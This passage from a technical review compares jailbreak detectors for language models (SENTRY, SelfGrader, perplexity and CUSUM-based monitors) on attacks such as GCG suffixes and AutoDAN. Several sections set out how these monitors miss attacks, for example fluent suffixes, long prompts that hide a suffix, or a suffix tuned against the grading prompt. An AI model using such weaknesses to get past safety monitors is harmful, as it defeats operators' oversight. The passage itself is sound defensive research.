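The threshold is the 75th percentile of harmless prompts' scores, so the operator can set it without examples of attacks. This also means that about a quarter of those harmless prompts score above it.

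### SENTRY's results

The main test used 50 harmless prompts, 50 plain harmful requests and the same 50 harmful requests inside jailbreak templates. None of the attacks was an optimised suffix. The templates came from h4rm3l, a framework that combines known jailbreak techniques such as role-play, ciphers and inserted words.

The scores below are interquartile means, which average the middle half of the values. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that were attacks, and recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of attacks that were flagged.

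| Model | Harmless | Plain harmful | Attack | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.16 | 0.23 | 1.22 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.98 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
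| Vicuna-13B | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.70 | 0.33 |

On the Llama models, SENTRY caught nearly all the successful attacks. The precision figures imply that it also flagged some of the other prompts, which included both harmless prompts and harmful requests that the model refused: about 14% on Llama-2-7B, 19% on Llama-3-8B and 40% on Llama-3.2-3B. On Vicuna, attacks scored slightly lower than harmless prompts, and SENTRY caught only a third of the attacks. Rubenbauer and colleagues attribute this to Vicuna's weak safety training. They also tested Falcon3-7B, but the attacks never worked on it.

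The relevance weights helped on most models. Without them, precision on Llama-3-8B fell from 0.72 to 0.53 at the same recall. The weights made no difference on Llama-2-7B, and the unweighted average did better on Vicuna.

A larger test used 200 prompts of each kind. The F1 score for attacks was 0.77–0.82 on the four Llama models and 0.59 on Vicuna.

A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms, but how far an operator could raise it depends on which harmless prompts the service receives. On Llama-3-8B, three quarters of the original 50 harmless prompts scored below 0.21. When Rubenbauer and colleagues scored 2,000 prompts from another collection, three quarters scored below 0.34, while a quarter of the attacks scored below 0.33. A threshold of about 0.33 would therefore catch roughly three quarters of the attacks and flag roughly a quarter of these harmless prompts. Some of the 2,000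 may have been harmful requests that the model answered, because the researchers counted every prompt the model didn't refuse as harmless.

The 50 attack prompts cover a narrow range of attacks, because on each model they all used the same template and differed only in the request inside it. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the lower quartile, upper quartile and interquartile mean of the attack scores were all 0.81, so at least half of the replies probably opened with the same ten tokens. The high scores may reflect an odd template more than a harmful reply. Putting harmless requests inside the same template would show whether the template is responsible.

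Other measurements give less reason to expect uncertainty to reveal attacks in general. Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, measured entropy over the tokens of the prompt, not the reply. Average entropy barely separated harmful from harmless prompts, and over the course of a harmful prompt, entropy tended to fall on Llama and Qwen but rise on Gemma.

Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct check in *TERM*. They monitored replies from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B to seven kinds of jailbreak, including GCG, and raised an alarm as soon as one token passed a threshold. They set the threshold so that at most 5% of the harmless training prompts would trigger an alarm within 32 tokens. The table shows the share of attack prompts detected.

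| Signal | Step 1 | Step 8 | Step 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the output distribution | 4.9% | 9.3% | 16.0% |
| One minus the highest token probability | 2.7% | 6.8% | 14.8% |
| Entropy of the model's attention | 36.0% | 60.9% | 75.1% |

The middle row is closely related to SENTRY, because under greedy decoding it ranks tokens in the same order as their negative log-probabilities. The low figures don't directly test TokenSAR, since Dang and colleagues neither averaged over tokens nor weighted them. They also counted attacks that the model refused, and their harmless prompts were meant to look sensitive. Still, a signal that catches 16% of attacks at a target false-alarm rate of 5% is a weak basis for a monitor, and the attention result suggests that much of the useful information doesn't reach the output probabilities.

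### Reading a rating from the number tokens

*SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) asks the model directly for its judgement. Before the model answers, SelfGrader places the user's prompt inside a grading prompt that lists categories of harm, explains a numerical scale, and ends with "Score:". It then takes the logits of the number tokens at the next position. The model generates no text in this pass, so the result doesn't depend on which number it would sample. The grader can be the model that will answer or a separate one.

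SelfGrader runs this pass twice, once asking how malicious the prompt is and once asking how safe it is. On a scale from 0 to $Q-1$, let $l_q$ be the logit of the number $q$. The rating for one pass is the average of the numbers, weighted by their probabilities:

$$s = \sum_{q=0}^{Q-1} q \cdot \frac{e^{l_q/\rho}}{\sum_{r=0}^{Q-1} e^{l_r/\rho}},$$

where $\rho$ is a temperature. The final score combines the two ratings after reversing the one for safety:

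$$S = \lambda s_{\text{malicious}} + (1-\lambda)(Q - 1 - s_{\text{safe}}).$$

By default $\lambda$ is 0.5, and SelfGrader blocks the prompt if $S$ is above the middle of the scale.

Take a scale from 0 to 9 with these invented probabilities:

| Pass | Probabilities | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| How malicious? | 0.40 on "2", 0.30 on "8", 0.30 on "9" | 5.9 |
| How safe? | 0.50 on "1", 0.30 on "3", 0.20 on "6" | 2.6 |

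Reversing the safety rating gives 9 − 2.6 = 6.4, so the final score is 6.15 and SelfGrader blocks the prompt. Under greedy decoding, the first pass would have returned "2", which suggests a fairly harmless prompt, even though the model gave 60% of the probability to "8" and "9".

SelfGrader also keeps only the most probable fifth of the numbers and rescales their probabilities before averaging. On the scale of 0 to 100 used for Llama 3, this leaves 20 numbers. The calculation needs only differences between logits, so log-probabilities are enough. An interface that returns the 20 most likely tokens might therefore suffice if nearly all of them are numbers. Vicuna's tokenizer represents only single-digit numbers as single tokens, so SelfGrader uses a scale of 0 to 9 for that model.

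### Anchoring the scale

The grading prompt includes example questions with scores to show the model what each number means as a measure of harm. In the malicious version, a question about baking a chocolate cake scores 0 and one about blackmailing a coworker scores 9. Zhang and colleagues call these examples anchors. They generated them with GPT-5 to cover different harms and degrees of severity, used the same model to filter out inconsistent ones, and checked the rest by hand. The anchors are ordinary questions and scores, so the operator doesn't have to collect working jailbreaks.

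Zhang and colleagues removed the components one at a time on Llama-3-8B:

| Version | GCG prompts that passed | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Full SelfGrader | 2% | 1.9% |
| Without anchors | 62% | 0.7% |
| Without the safety rating | 1% | 29.3% |
| Without the malicious rating | 49% | 0.2% |

The right-hand column is an average over four sets of harmless prompts. Without the safety rating, SelfGrader blocked 77% of the programming tasks in one of those sets. So neither rating is well calibrated by itself, and averaging them cancels much of the error.

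They also derive a bound on how far a rating can be from the score that the operator's safety policy would give. The bound assumes that the anchors are enough for the model to identify that policy. One term in the bound is the length of the scale times the model's error in assigning probability to the numbers. On a scale of 0 to 100, an error of 0.05 would make this term five points. An operator cannot easily measure such quantities, so tests on real prompts are a better guide.

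### Results on optimised suffixes

Zhang and colleagues generated 100 GCG prompts for each target model. In the table below, OR-Bench is a set of harmless prompts that look harmful.

| Model | GCG success without a guard | GCG prompts that passed | AlpacaEval blocked | OR-Bench blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 13% | 2% | 1.36% | 6.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
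| Vicuna-13B | 89% | 0% | 0.37% | 1.6% |

The two prompts that SelfGrader did not block on Llama-3-8B did not produce harmful answers. The Vicuna results are the best evidence, because most of the suffixes worked on that model and SelfGrader still blocked every prompt. Most of the prompts for the other models were failed attacks.

These results make sense because a GCG prompt still contains the harmful request in plain language. The search optimised the suffix to produce an affirmative reply after the model's usual chat template, not a low number after "Score:". A separate safety model can also recognise the request. GuardReasoner, which reasons about a prompt before classifying it, let none of the GCG prompts for Llama-3-8B through, but it took 11.9 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.77 seconds for SelfGrader.

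SelfGrader did worse when the model had more trouble recognising the harm. On Vicuna, 55% of handwritten jailbreaks and 37% of harmful requests in Bengali passed. On Llama-3-8B, 12% of the Bengali requests passed, as did 20% of prompts from TAP, an attack in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the request.

Some of the figures need replication. On both Qwen models, SelfGrader blocked all of roughly 2,200 attack prompts in the main comparison and none of roughly 2,100 harmless ones, including 1,000 chosen because they look harmful. The results on Llama-3-8B also depend heavily on the settings. With the defaults, 1.3% of handwritten jailbreaks passed. Changing $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 0.4 let 36.9% through, and keeping 10 or 40 numbers instead of 20 let about 8% through. The same jailbreaks appear in the main results, so the defaults may suit them better than new prompts.

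### Whether a suffix can change the rating

Both grading passes include the user's prompt, with any suffix, in their input. The user's prompt comes just before the end of the grading prompt, so the suffix can influence the model's rating through attention. Nothing in the design prevents a suffix from lowering the score.

Zhang and colleagues used a random search to look for a suffix that makes the token "0" more likely. They appended it to handwritten jailbreaks, and SelfGrader blocked all of them. But similar suffixes aimed at the other two guards in the test also had little effect. Llama Guard let through 47% of the jailbreaks with its suffix and 56% without, and SelfDefend let through 29% with its suffix and 26% without. The search seems to have produced weak attacks on all three guards.

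Zhang and colleagues suggest that the suffix may lose its effect once the long grading prompt surrounds it. This implies that the search did not optimise the suffix inside the full prompt. An attacker who knew that prompt could do so, and the test provides little evidence about such an attack. They also list manipulation of the grading prompt or the number logits as a remaining risk.

Using two opposite scales gives some protection. If a suffix pushes both ratings towards zero, the malicious rating indicates a harmless prompt and the safety rating indicates a dangerous one. With equal weights, the combined score then moves towards the middle of the scale instead of the safe end. To get a low score, the suffix has to push the two ratings in opposite directions and still make the target model comply.

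### Cost, delay and what each method detects

| | SENTRY | SelfGrader |
|---|---|---|
| Extra passes through the model | None | Two |
| Reply tokens needed before a decision | Ten | None |
| Other computation | Ten comparisons of word vectors | None of note |
| Material for setting it up | Harmless prompts | Scored example questions |
| Attack examples for training | None | None |

SENTRY needs less extra computation because the ten tokens can become the start of the normal reply. An operator who wants to block an attack only has to hold them back until the score is ready. SelfGrader can decide before the reply begins, but it has to process the grading instructions and the user's prompt twice. This took 0.77 seconds on Llama-3-8B, where an unguarded reply took 0.86 seconds. On the other three models it took 0.74–1.33 seconds, or 13–25% of the time for a reply. The instructions and anchors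 come before the user's prompt and never change, so an operator could reduce the delay by storing the model's computations for them.

An operator still needs attacks to test both methods. Without them, the operator could not know that SENTRY fails on Vicuna or that SelfGrader misses many of the handwritten jailbreaks on that model.

SENTRY detects low confidence in the wording of a reply, whatever the cause, so an unusual harmless request could score high. Plain harmful requests often score low because the model refuses them with a stock phrase. Llama-2-7B's typical score on these requests was 0.01. A suffix that makes a compliant opening almost certain could score as low as a refusal. The published tests of SENTRY don't show how often this happens because they include no optimised suffixes.

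SelfGrader detects whatever its categories and anchors define as harmful. When Zhang and colleagues added medical advice to the forbidden categories and supplied suitable anchors, the share of MedQA medical exam questions it blocked rose from 0.4% to 94.3%, while false positives on AlpacaEval hardly changed. SelfGrader should therefore also flag a plain harmful request that the model would have refused anyway. That is acceptable for a filter that blocks harmful requests, but the operator cannot tell from an alert whether the prompt contained an adversarial suffix. Comparing the score with and without the end of the prompt would not show whether there was a suffix either, because the harmful request alone may be enough to trigger the alert.

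## Comparing with monitors that read the prompt's probabilities

A monitor can also look for the suffix itself by checking the probabilities the model assigns to the prompt's tokens. This approach is older and simpler than scoring the reply, and it works well on GCG. In the FJD tests, a perplexity filter separated GCG prompts from harmless ones better than FJD did on four of six models. Perplexity filters are much worse at detecting suffixes that read like ordinary text.

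### Perplexity and how it hides a short suffix

The negative log-probability of a token is called its surprisal. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal over a text of $n$ tokens:

$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right).$$

Suppose the four tokens of a short prompt have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.2. Their product is 0.01, so the perplexity is $0.01^{-1/4}$, or 3.2. On average, the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens. If the last token had a probability of 0.0002 instead, the perplexity would be 17.8.

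Because perplexity is an average over all of a prompt's tokens, a long prompt can hide a short suffix. The next table uses a hypothetical request with a perplexity of 20, followed by a garbled 20-token suffix with a perplexity of 5,000.

| Tokens before the suffix | Perplexity of the whole prompt |
|---|---|
| 20 | 316 |
| 80 | 60 |
| 480 | 25 |

The suffix is equally strange in all three prompts, but in the longest one it raises the perplexity only from 20 to 25, a far smaller difference than the variation in perplexity among harmless prompts.

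### GPT-2 perplexity and prompt length

*Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (Alon and Kamfonas, 2023) reported an early test in August 2023, a month after the GCG paper. Alon and Kamfonas generated about 1,400 GCG prompts on Vicuna-7B and measured their perplexity with GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000. The only prompts below 200 still had the row of exclamation marks from which the search starts, and Alon and Kamfonas did not count these as real attacks.

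"Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity" compared the attacks with about 175,000 harmless prompts, including exam questions, programming tasks and conversations with GPT-4. Some of these prompts had a perplexity ten times higher than the attacks. Many were single words or short phrases, and others contained code, mathematics, misspellings or languages other than English.

Short prompts caused many of the false alarms, while a prompt with a suffix is always fairly long. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained LightGBM, which combines many decision trees, on perplexity and token count. They scored it with F2, a variant of F1 that weights missed attacks more than false alarms.

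| Rule | F2, all attacks | F2, GCG only |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity above 400 | 83.3% | 87.0% |
| Perplexity above 1,000 | 87.2% | 91.6% |
| Perplexity and length | 94.2% | 99.1% |

Judging by its scores, the threshold of 400 caught nearly every GCG prompt and raised about 270 false alarms on some 26,000 harmless test prompts. That is a false positive rate of only 1%, but attacks were so rare in the test set that there were three false alarms for every four attacks caught. The classifier caught 355 of 359 GCG prompts, and its scores imply only one or two false alarms.

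The perplexity classifier missed all 23 handwritten jailbreaks in the test set, which were similar in perplexity to normal text. Its result on GCG also depends on a narrow set of attacks, since all the prompts came from 67 requests. A random split almost certainly put the same requests in the training and test sets. A classifier that has learned the usual length of a short request plus a suffix might not recognise the same suffix after a long document.

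Windowed perplexity handles long prompts more directly by averaging surprisal over short stretches of the prompt and using the highest average. A ten-token window that lies entirely inside the suffix gives the same value however much text comes before it. But a long harmless prompt contains many windows, and an unusual name or a line of code in one of them can cause a false alarm. Alon and Kamfonas cite another group's windowed filter that rejected about 7% of AlpacaEval prompts.

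### Finding the suffix token by token

*Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2023; not the team behind MULI) presents a detector that tries to mark the suffix itself. It classifies each token as more likely to come from normal language or from random noise. For normal language, GPT-2 computes the surprisal $s_i$ of token $i$. For noise, every token has the same probability, $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of tokens made up of ASCII characters (basic letters, digits and symbols).

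Let $c_i$ be 1 if the detector flags token $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. The detector chooses the labels that minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[(1-c_i)\,s_i + c_i \log N\big] + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} |c_{i+1} - c_i|.$$

Flagging a token lowers the detector's total penalty by $s_i - \log N$, which is positive only if the token is more surprising than noise would be. Each switch between flagged and unflagged tokens adds $\lambda$ to the total, so the detector tends to flag unbroken runs. The switching penalty has the wrong sign in the 2023 paper's main formula, and Hu, Wu and colleagues give the correct form on a 2025 conference poster. The poster's version also has a term that raises or lowers the penalty for every flag.

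Suppose $\log N$ is 7 and $\lambda$ is 5. Flagging a rare word with a surprisal of 9 in the middle of a normal sentence would lower the detector's objective by 2 but add 10 for the two switches, so the detector does not flag it. If a prompt ends in six tokens with surprisals of 10, 9, 4, 11, 10 and 9, flagging them all lowers the objective by 11 and adds only 5, because a run at the end of the prompt needs only one switch. The detector flags even the token with a surprisal of 4, because leaving it out would lower the objective by 3 but add 10 for two more switches.

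A second version of the detector treats the labels as random variables and computes the probability that each token belongs to an attack. Both versions take time proportional to the length of the prompt, and the smallest GPT-2 model runs on an ordinary processor and uses less than 1 GB of memory.

In a test on 107 GCG prompts and 107 plain requests, both versions classified every prompt correctly but were less accurate at locating the suffix. The version that minimises the formula above flagged 79% of all suffix tokens, and 63% of the tokens it flagged belonged to a suffix.

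The harmless prompts in this test were easy to classify because they were plain English requests from the same source as the attacks, without the code, foreign languages or short fragments that caused problems for Alon and Kamfonas. The token-level figures are identical to four decimal places for eight models, from GPT-2 to Llama-2-13B. Models that assign different probabilities should not produce exactly the same labels, and the paper does not explain why these did.

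If we ignore the extra term, the detector can flag a run only when its average surprisal is above $\log N$. It will therefore miss a fluent suffix, whose tokens are fairly likely under the model.

### Surprisal relative to entropy

A surprising token doesn't always mean that something is wrong with the text. At the start of a sentence, hundreds of words may be plausible, and any one of them will have a high surprisal. A monitor can allow for this by subtracting the entropy of the model's prediction at that position:

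$$\frac{-\log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}) - H_i}{\log |V|},$$

where $H_i$ is the entropy of the distribution from which the model predicts token $i$ and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. Entropy is the surprisal the model expects on average, so this measure averages zero over text that the model generates by sampling from its own predictions.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a token with a surprisal of 8 scores 0.09 where the entropy is 7, and 0.69 where the entropy is 0.5. Only the second score suggests text that doesn't belong, because the model had assigned most of the probability to a few other tokens. The measure might reduce false alarms on names and sentence openings, but an operator would have to test it on labelled attacks before relying on it. It has no obvious advantage on fluent suffixes, because the surprisal of their tokens is seldom far above the entropy.

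### Adding up small rises in entropy

CPD Online, the detector that Alshaalan and Rodrigues compared with SPD, uses the entropy itself. They suggest that high entropy helps an attacker who wants a fluent suffix, because it leaves more plausible tokens to choose from. Each token can then look normal while the entropy stays slightly raised throughout the suffix.

CPD Online first measures what is normal for the deployment. The operator's system prompt is the same for every request, so its entropies $H_i^{\text{sys}}$ can serve as a baseline. The detector takes their median $\hat\mu_0$ and computes a measure of spread:

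$$\hat\sigma_0 = 1.4826 \cdot \text{median}\,|H_i^{\text{sys}} - \hat\mu_0|.$$

Medians keep a few extreme tokens from distorting the baseline, and the constant makes $\hat\sigma_0$ match the standard deviation when the data follow a normal distribution. The detector then standardises the entropy at each token of the user's message:

$$Z_t = \frac{H_t - \hat\mu_0}{\hat\sigma_0}.$$

It adds these values up with CUSUM, a rule that the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 for inspecting a continuous process:

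$$W_t = \max(0,\; W_{t-1} + Z_t - k), \qquad W_0 = 0.$$

The detector raises an alarm when $W_t$ reaches a threshold $h$. The slack $k$ is subtracted at every token to absorb small fluctuations, and it is zero in the main experiments. The sum never falls below zero, so a long calm stretch can't offset the rise from a later attack and hide it.

The following example uses invented entropies, a baseline median of 2, a spread of 0.5 and a threshold of 4. The suffix begins at the third token of the attack prompt.

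| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompt, entropy | 1.8 | 3.2 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| $Z_t$ | −0.4 | 2.4 | −1.4 | −1.0 | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| $W_t$ | 0 | 2.4 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Attack prompt, entropy | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| $Z_t$ | −0.4 | −0.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| $W_t$ | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

The harmless prompt has the highest single entropy, 3.2, but the next two tokens bring the sum back to zero. No token in the attack prompt goes above 2.7, yet the sum keeps growing and triggers an alarm at the sixth token. The detector takes the first token after the sum was last zero as the start of the suffix, and here it correctly identifies the third token.

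Real thresholds are much higher. Alshaalan and Rodrigues report a threshold of 43.9 for Llama-2-7B on their conference poster. A suffix whose entropies average one unit above the baseline would need 44 tokens to reach it, and a 20-token suffix would need to average about 2.2 units above the baseline. On the same model, the sum rises abruptly on GCG suffixes and more gradually on fluent ones.

The evidence for CPD Online is experimental, because CUSUM's optimality proofs do not apply to it. Those proofs assume independent observations and a likelihood ratio, but neighbouring tokens depend on each other and entropy only loosely indicates a change in the text.

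### CPD Online on fluent suffixes

Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested it on 1,012 attacks. Of these, 200 came from GCG and the rest from four methods whose output is often fluent: AutoDAN, AutoDAN-HGA, AdvPrompter and BEAST. The AutoDAN in this list writes a readable suffix one token at a time. AutoDAN-HGA is a variant of a different method, the genetic algorithm used in SPD's tests, which is also called AutoDAN.

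They also chose harmless prompts that would be hard for a perplexity filter to tell from attacks. These were 1,012 questions and instructions in several languages, with perplexities matched to those of the fluent attacks. The perplexity of the whole prompt separated the two groups only about as well as chance, with an AUC of 0.46–0.51. The table below compares CPD Online with windowed perplexity at the window length that worked best on each model.

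| Model | F1, windowed | F1, CPD Online | AUC, windowed | AUC, CPD Online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

CPD Online did clearly better on the Llama models and Qwen2.5-14B, and about equally well on Vicuna-7B. These scores are less impressive than they look, because half the prompts were attacks and flagging every prompt would give an F1 score of 0.67. In a smaller test on Llama-2-7B, at the threshold with the best F1 score, CPD Online caught 84% of attacks and flagged 29% of harmless prompts, compared with 82% and 37% for windowed perplexity. That is too many false alarms to block requests based on this signal alone.

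CPD Online's advantage over windowed perplexity grew when the harmless prompts had higher perplexity. Alshaalan and Rodrigues repeated the smaller test with harmless prompts chosen to have about three times the perplexity of the fluent attacks, and set new thresholds for them. CPD Online still caught 84% of the attacks and flagged 18% of the harmless prompts, while windowed perplexity flagged 99% of the harmless prompts.

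CPD Online is also better at finding where the attack starts. In the main test on Llama-2-7B, 80% of its alarms started inside a suffix, and the other 20% were false alarms on harmless prompts. None started before the suffix in an attack prompt. With windowed perplexity, only 17–46% of alarms fell entirely inside the suffix, depending on the window length.

An ablation on Llama-2-7B suggests that adding up the signal matters more than the choice of entropy:

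| F1 | Surprisal | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Highest single token | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| CUSUM | 0.87 | 0.82 |

CUSUM worked better on surprisal, the quantity from which perplexity is computed, than on entropy. Fluent suffixes therefore still tend to raise surprisal, but by too little at any one point for a windowed filter to detect reliably. Alshaalan and Rodrigues kept entropy because they could calibrate it on the system prompt. An operator who has harmless traffic for calibration should also try surprisal.

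CPD Online lost its lead over windowed perplexity when the researchers set the threshold without one kind of attack and then tested on that kind. Average F1 was 0.45–0.49 for CPD Online and 0.47–0.51 for windowed perplexity. The scores are low partly because harmless prompts far outnumbered attacks of any single kind. The comparison slightly favours windowed perplexity, because the researchers picked its best window length for each test after seeing the results. Still, CPD Online's advantage in the main table seems to depend on setting the threshold with examples of every kind of attack.

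CPD Online's performance also depends on the slack $k$. Raising $k$ to 0.5 made it perform worse than windowed perplexity on both Vicuna models, while lowering $k$ to −0.5 raised F1 on all six models, by 0.08 on Vicuna-7B. A negative slack adds to the sum at every token, so it falls outside the standard CUSUM method. Long harmless prompts could therefore build up a score simply because of their length.

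### Entropy trends at intermediate layers

CPD Online uses entropies from the model's final output. In their June 2026 paper, Nikolenko and colleagues instead estimated entropy inside the network with the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to an earlier layer's activations to get a rough next-token prediction. They claim that whether entropy rises or falls over a prompt is a better indicator of harm than its average.

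They measured the direction of entropy change in two main ways. Monotonicity is the share of steps from one token to the next in which entropy moves in the direction typical of harmful prompts for that model. Kendall's tau is the share of all pairs of positions in which entropy rises from the earlier position to the later one, minus the share in which it falls. If the entropies are 5, 4, 4.5 and 3, two of the three steps go down, so downward monotonicity is 0.67. Five of the six pairs go down and one goes up, so Kendall's tau is −0.67.

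The table gives the AUC for separating harmful requests in AdvBench from ordinary conversation, about two thirds of the way through each network.

| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average entropy | 0.669 | 0.889 | 0.617 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.793 | 0.826 | 0.808 |
| Monotonicity | 0.971 | 0.939 | 0.741 |

The claim holds for Llama and Gemma, but for Qwen3 average entropy did better than Kendall's tau. The advantage of intermediate layers also varies by model. Averaged over six pairs of data sets, the AUC of Kendall's tau fell from 0.796 to 0.458 between the intermediate and final layers for Gemma, but only from 0.752 to 0.743 for Qwen3.

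These results provide little evidence about adversarial suffixes, because the harmful prompts were requests from standard test sets with no optimised suffixes, and the researchers did not check whether any model complied. When they used harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones, the average AUC of monotonicity fell to 0.35 on Llama and Qwen3 and 0.44 on Gemma. They conclude that the signal reflects how a prompt is built more than whether it is harmful. Prompt length or topic might explain some of the signal, but they leave that comparison to future work.

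### Prompt and reply probabilities on the same attacks

Candogan and colleagues ran a perplexity filter on the prompts they used to test SPD. The target model computed the perplexity, and they set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any plain request in AdvBench. The first three rows show the share of attacks it caught, and the last two show its false positives.

| | Llama 2 | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
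| GCG | 98.63% | 75.33% |
| AutoDAN | 0% | 0% |
| PAP | – | 0% |
| AlpacaEval (false positives) | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| QNLI (false positives) | 3.55% | 2.65% |

On Llama 2, the filter caught almost as many GCG prompts as SPD, without training on any attacks. It missed every AutoDAN prompt, while SPD caught at least 95% of them on both models. On Vicuna, SPD also did much better on GCG, but it flagged about five times as many harmless prompts as the filter. The paper reports that the filter caught 100% of PAIR prompts, which is hard to believe because those prompts are readable and the paper names PAIR among the attacks that avoid this defence.

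The methods differ on AutoDAN because they measure different things. An AutoDAN prefix is ordinary English, so its wording is not improbable, but it still changes how the model begins its reply. But a prompt-side monitor can use entropy instead of perplexity. CPD Online does this, and it scored higher than SPD in the limited comparison described earlier.

### Choosing between them and combining them

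A prompt-side monitor is the better choice when garbled suffixes are the main concern, or when the operator cannot get token probabilities from the target model. GPT-2 can score a prompt before the operator sends it to a closed model. The monitor also flags failed attacks, which Alon and Kamfonas considered important for identifying malicious users. It suits a service with mostly plain English traffic better than one that handles code or many languages.

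An output-side monitor is more useful than a prompt-side one against readable jailbreaks, if the operator has tested it on the model being monitored. It can also avoid flagging a strange prompt that doesn't affect the reply.

Flagging a prompt when either a perplexity filter or an output-side monitor raises an alarm would help most where the output-side monitor is weak on GCG. For example, FJD missed 38% of GCG prompts on Vicuna-7B, and a perplexity filter is strong on those. The filter would add little to SPD, which already catches nearly all GCG prompts. The attacks SPD misses on Vicuna are mostly readable, and these tend to have normal perplexity. The combined false positive rate would be at least as high as the higher of the two monitors' rates and could be as high as their sum.

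Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested a different combination, in which CPD Online selects the prompts to send to the safety classifier Llama Guard. On a stream of 17,297 prompts, 4.2% of them attacks, this avoided 42% of the calls to the first version of Llama Guard, compared with 18% when windowed perplexity was used to select prompts. The share of attacks caught fell from 85% to 82%, while the share of flagged prompts that were attacks rose from 77% to 81%. This arrangement cannot catch an attack that Llama Guard misses, because a prompt counts as unsafe only if both detectors flag it. A monitor that reads the reply's probabilities could replace Llama Guard, and the operator could then flag a prompt when either signal indicates an attack, or train one classifier on both.

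## Measuring false alarms and failures on unfamiliar prompts

Most published tests of these detectors use prompt sets with a large share of attacks, often of the same kinds as in the training data. On a live service, attacks are rarer and some are new. An operator therefore needs to know what a detector's error rates mean for real traffic and how those rates change when the prompts change.

### When attacks are rare

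Suppose a service receives one million prompts and 100 of them are attacks. This rate is an assumption, and the true one will vary between services. If $\pi$ is the share of prompts that are attacks, $T$ the true positive rate and $F$ the false positive rate, the share of flagged prompts that are attacks is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi T}{\pi T + (1-\pi) F}.$$

The table applies this to the published rates for SPD and MULI.

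| Detector | True positive rate | False positive rate | Attacks flagged | Harmless prompts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPD on Vicuna | 93.7% | 11.8% | 94 | 117,988 | 0.08% |
| SPD on Llama 2 | 99.8% | 0.25% | 100 | 2,500 | 3.8% |
| MULI on Llama 2 | 42.54% | 0.1% | 43 | 1,000 | 4.1% |

Someone reviewing SPD's alerts on Vicuna would read about 1,260 prompts for every real attack. SPD on Llama 2 has almost the same precision as MULI but catches more than twice as many attacks. The MULI row is based on the assumption that MULI detects attacks as often as it detects toxic prompts, which Hu and colleagues did not test. If one prompt in 100 were an attack, precision would rise to 7% for SPD on Vicuna and to about 80% for the other two.

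At the original rate of 100 attacks in a million prompts, even a detector that caught every attack would need a false positive rate of about 0.01% for half of its alerts to be real. MULI detected 24.03% of the toxic prompts in ToxicChat at that false positive rate. But the test set has only 4,721 harmless prompts, so a limit of 0.01% means that none of them triggered an alarm. The true false positive rate could still be as high as 0.06%.

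SPD's false positive rate of 0.25% on Llama 2 is even less certain, because it comes from one false alarm on 400 AlpacaEval prompts. The 95% confidence interval, a range of true rates reasonably compatible with that result, runs from 0.006% to 1.4%. A million prompts could therefore produce between about 60 and about 14,000 false alarms, with precision falling from 61% to 0.7% across that range. SPD raised no false alarms on 2,000 QNLI questions. Pooling the two sets gives a false positive rate of 0.04% and a precision of 19%, but this is a fair estimate only for a service that receives five short factual questions for every general instruction.

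### Attacks missing from the training data

Candogan and colleagues tested how SPD handles unfamiliar attacks by training it on one or two kinds of attack at a time. The table shows the share of each kind that SPD detected on Vicuna. Adaptive is another optimised attack, which they place in the same family as GCG. Its name does not mean that it tries to evade the monitor.

| Tested on | Trained on GCG | Trained on AutoDAN | Trained on GCG and AutoDAN | Trained on PAIR | Trained on GCG and PAIR |
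|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 98% | 0% | 97.67% | 34% | 99% |
| Adaptive | 70.88% | 0% | 63.29% | 46.20% | 92.41% |
| AutoDAN | 0% | 98.5% | 95.75% | 13.25% | 2.25% |
| PAIR | 5.33% | 0% | 13.33% | 82.67% | 70.67% |
| PAP | 36% | 2.53% | 44% | 84% | 68% |

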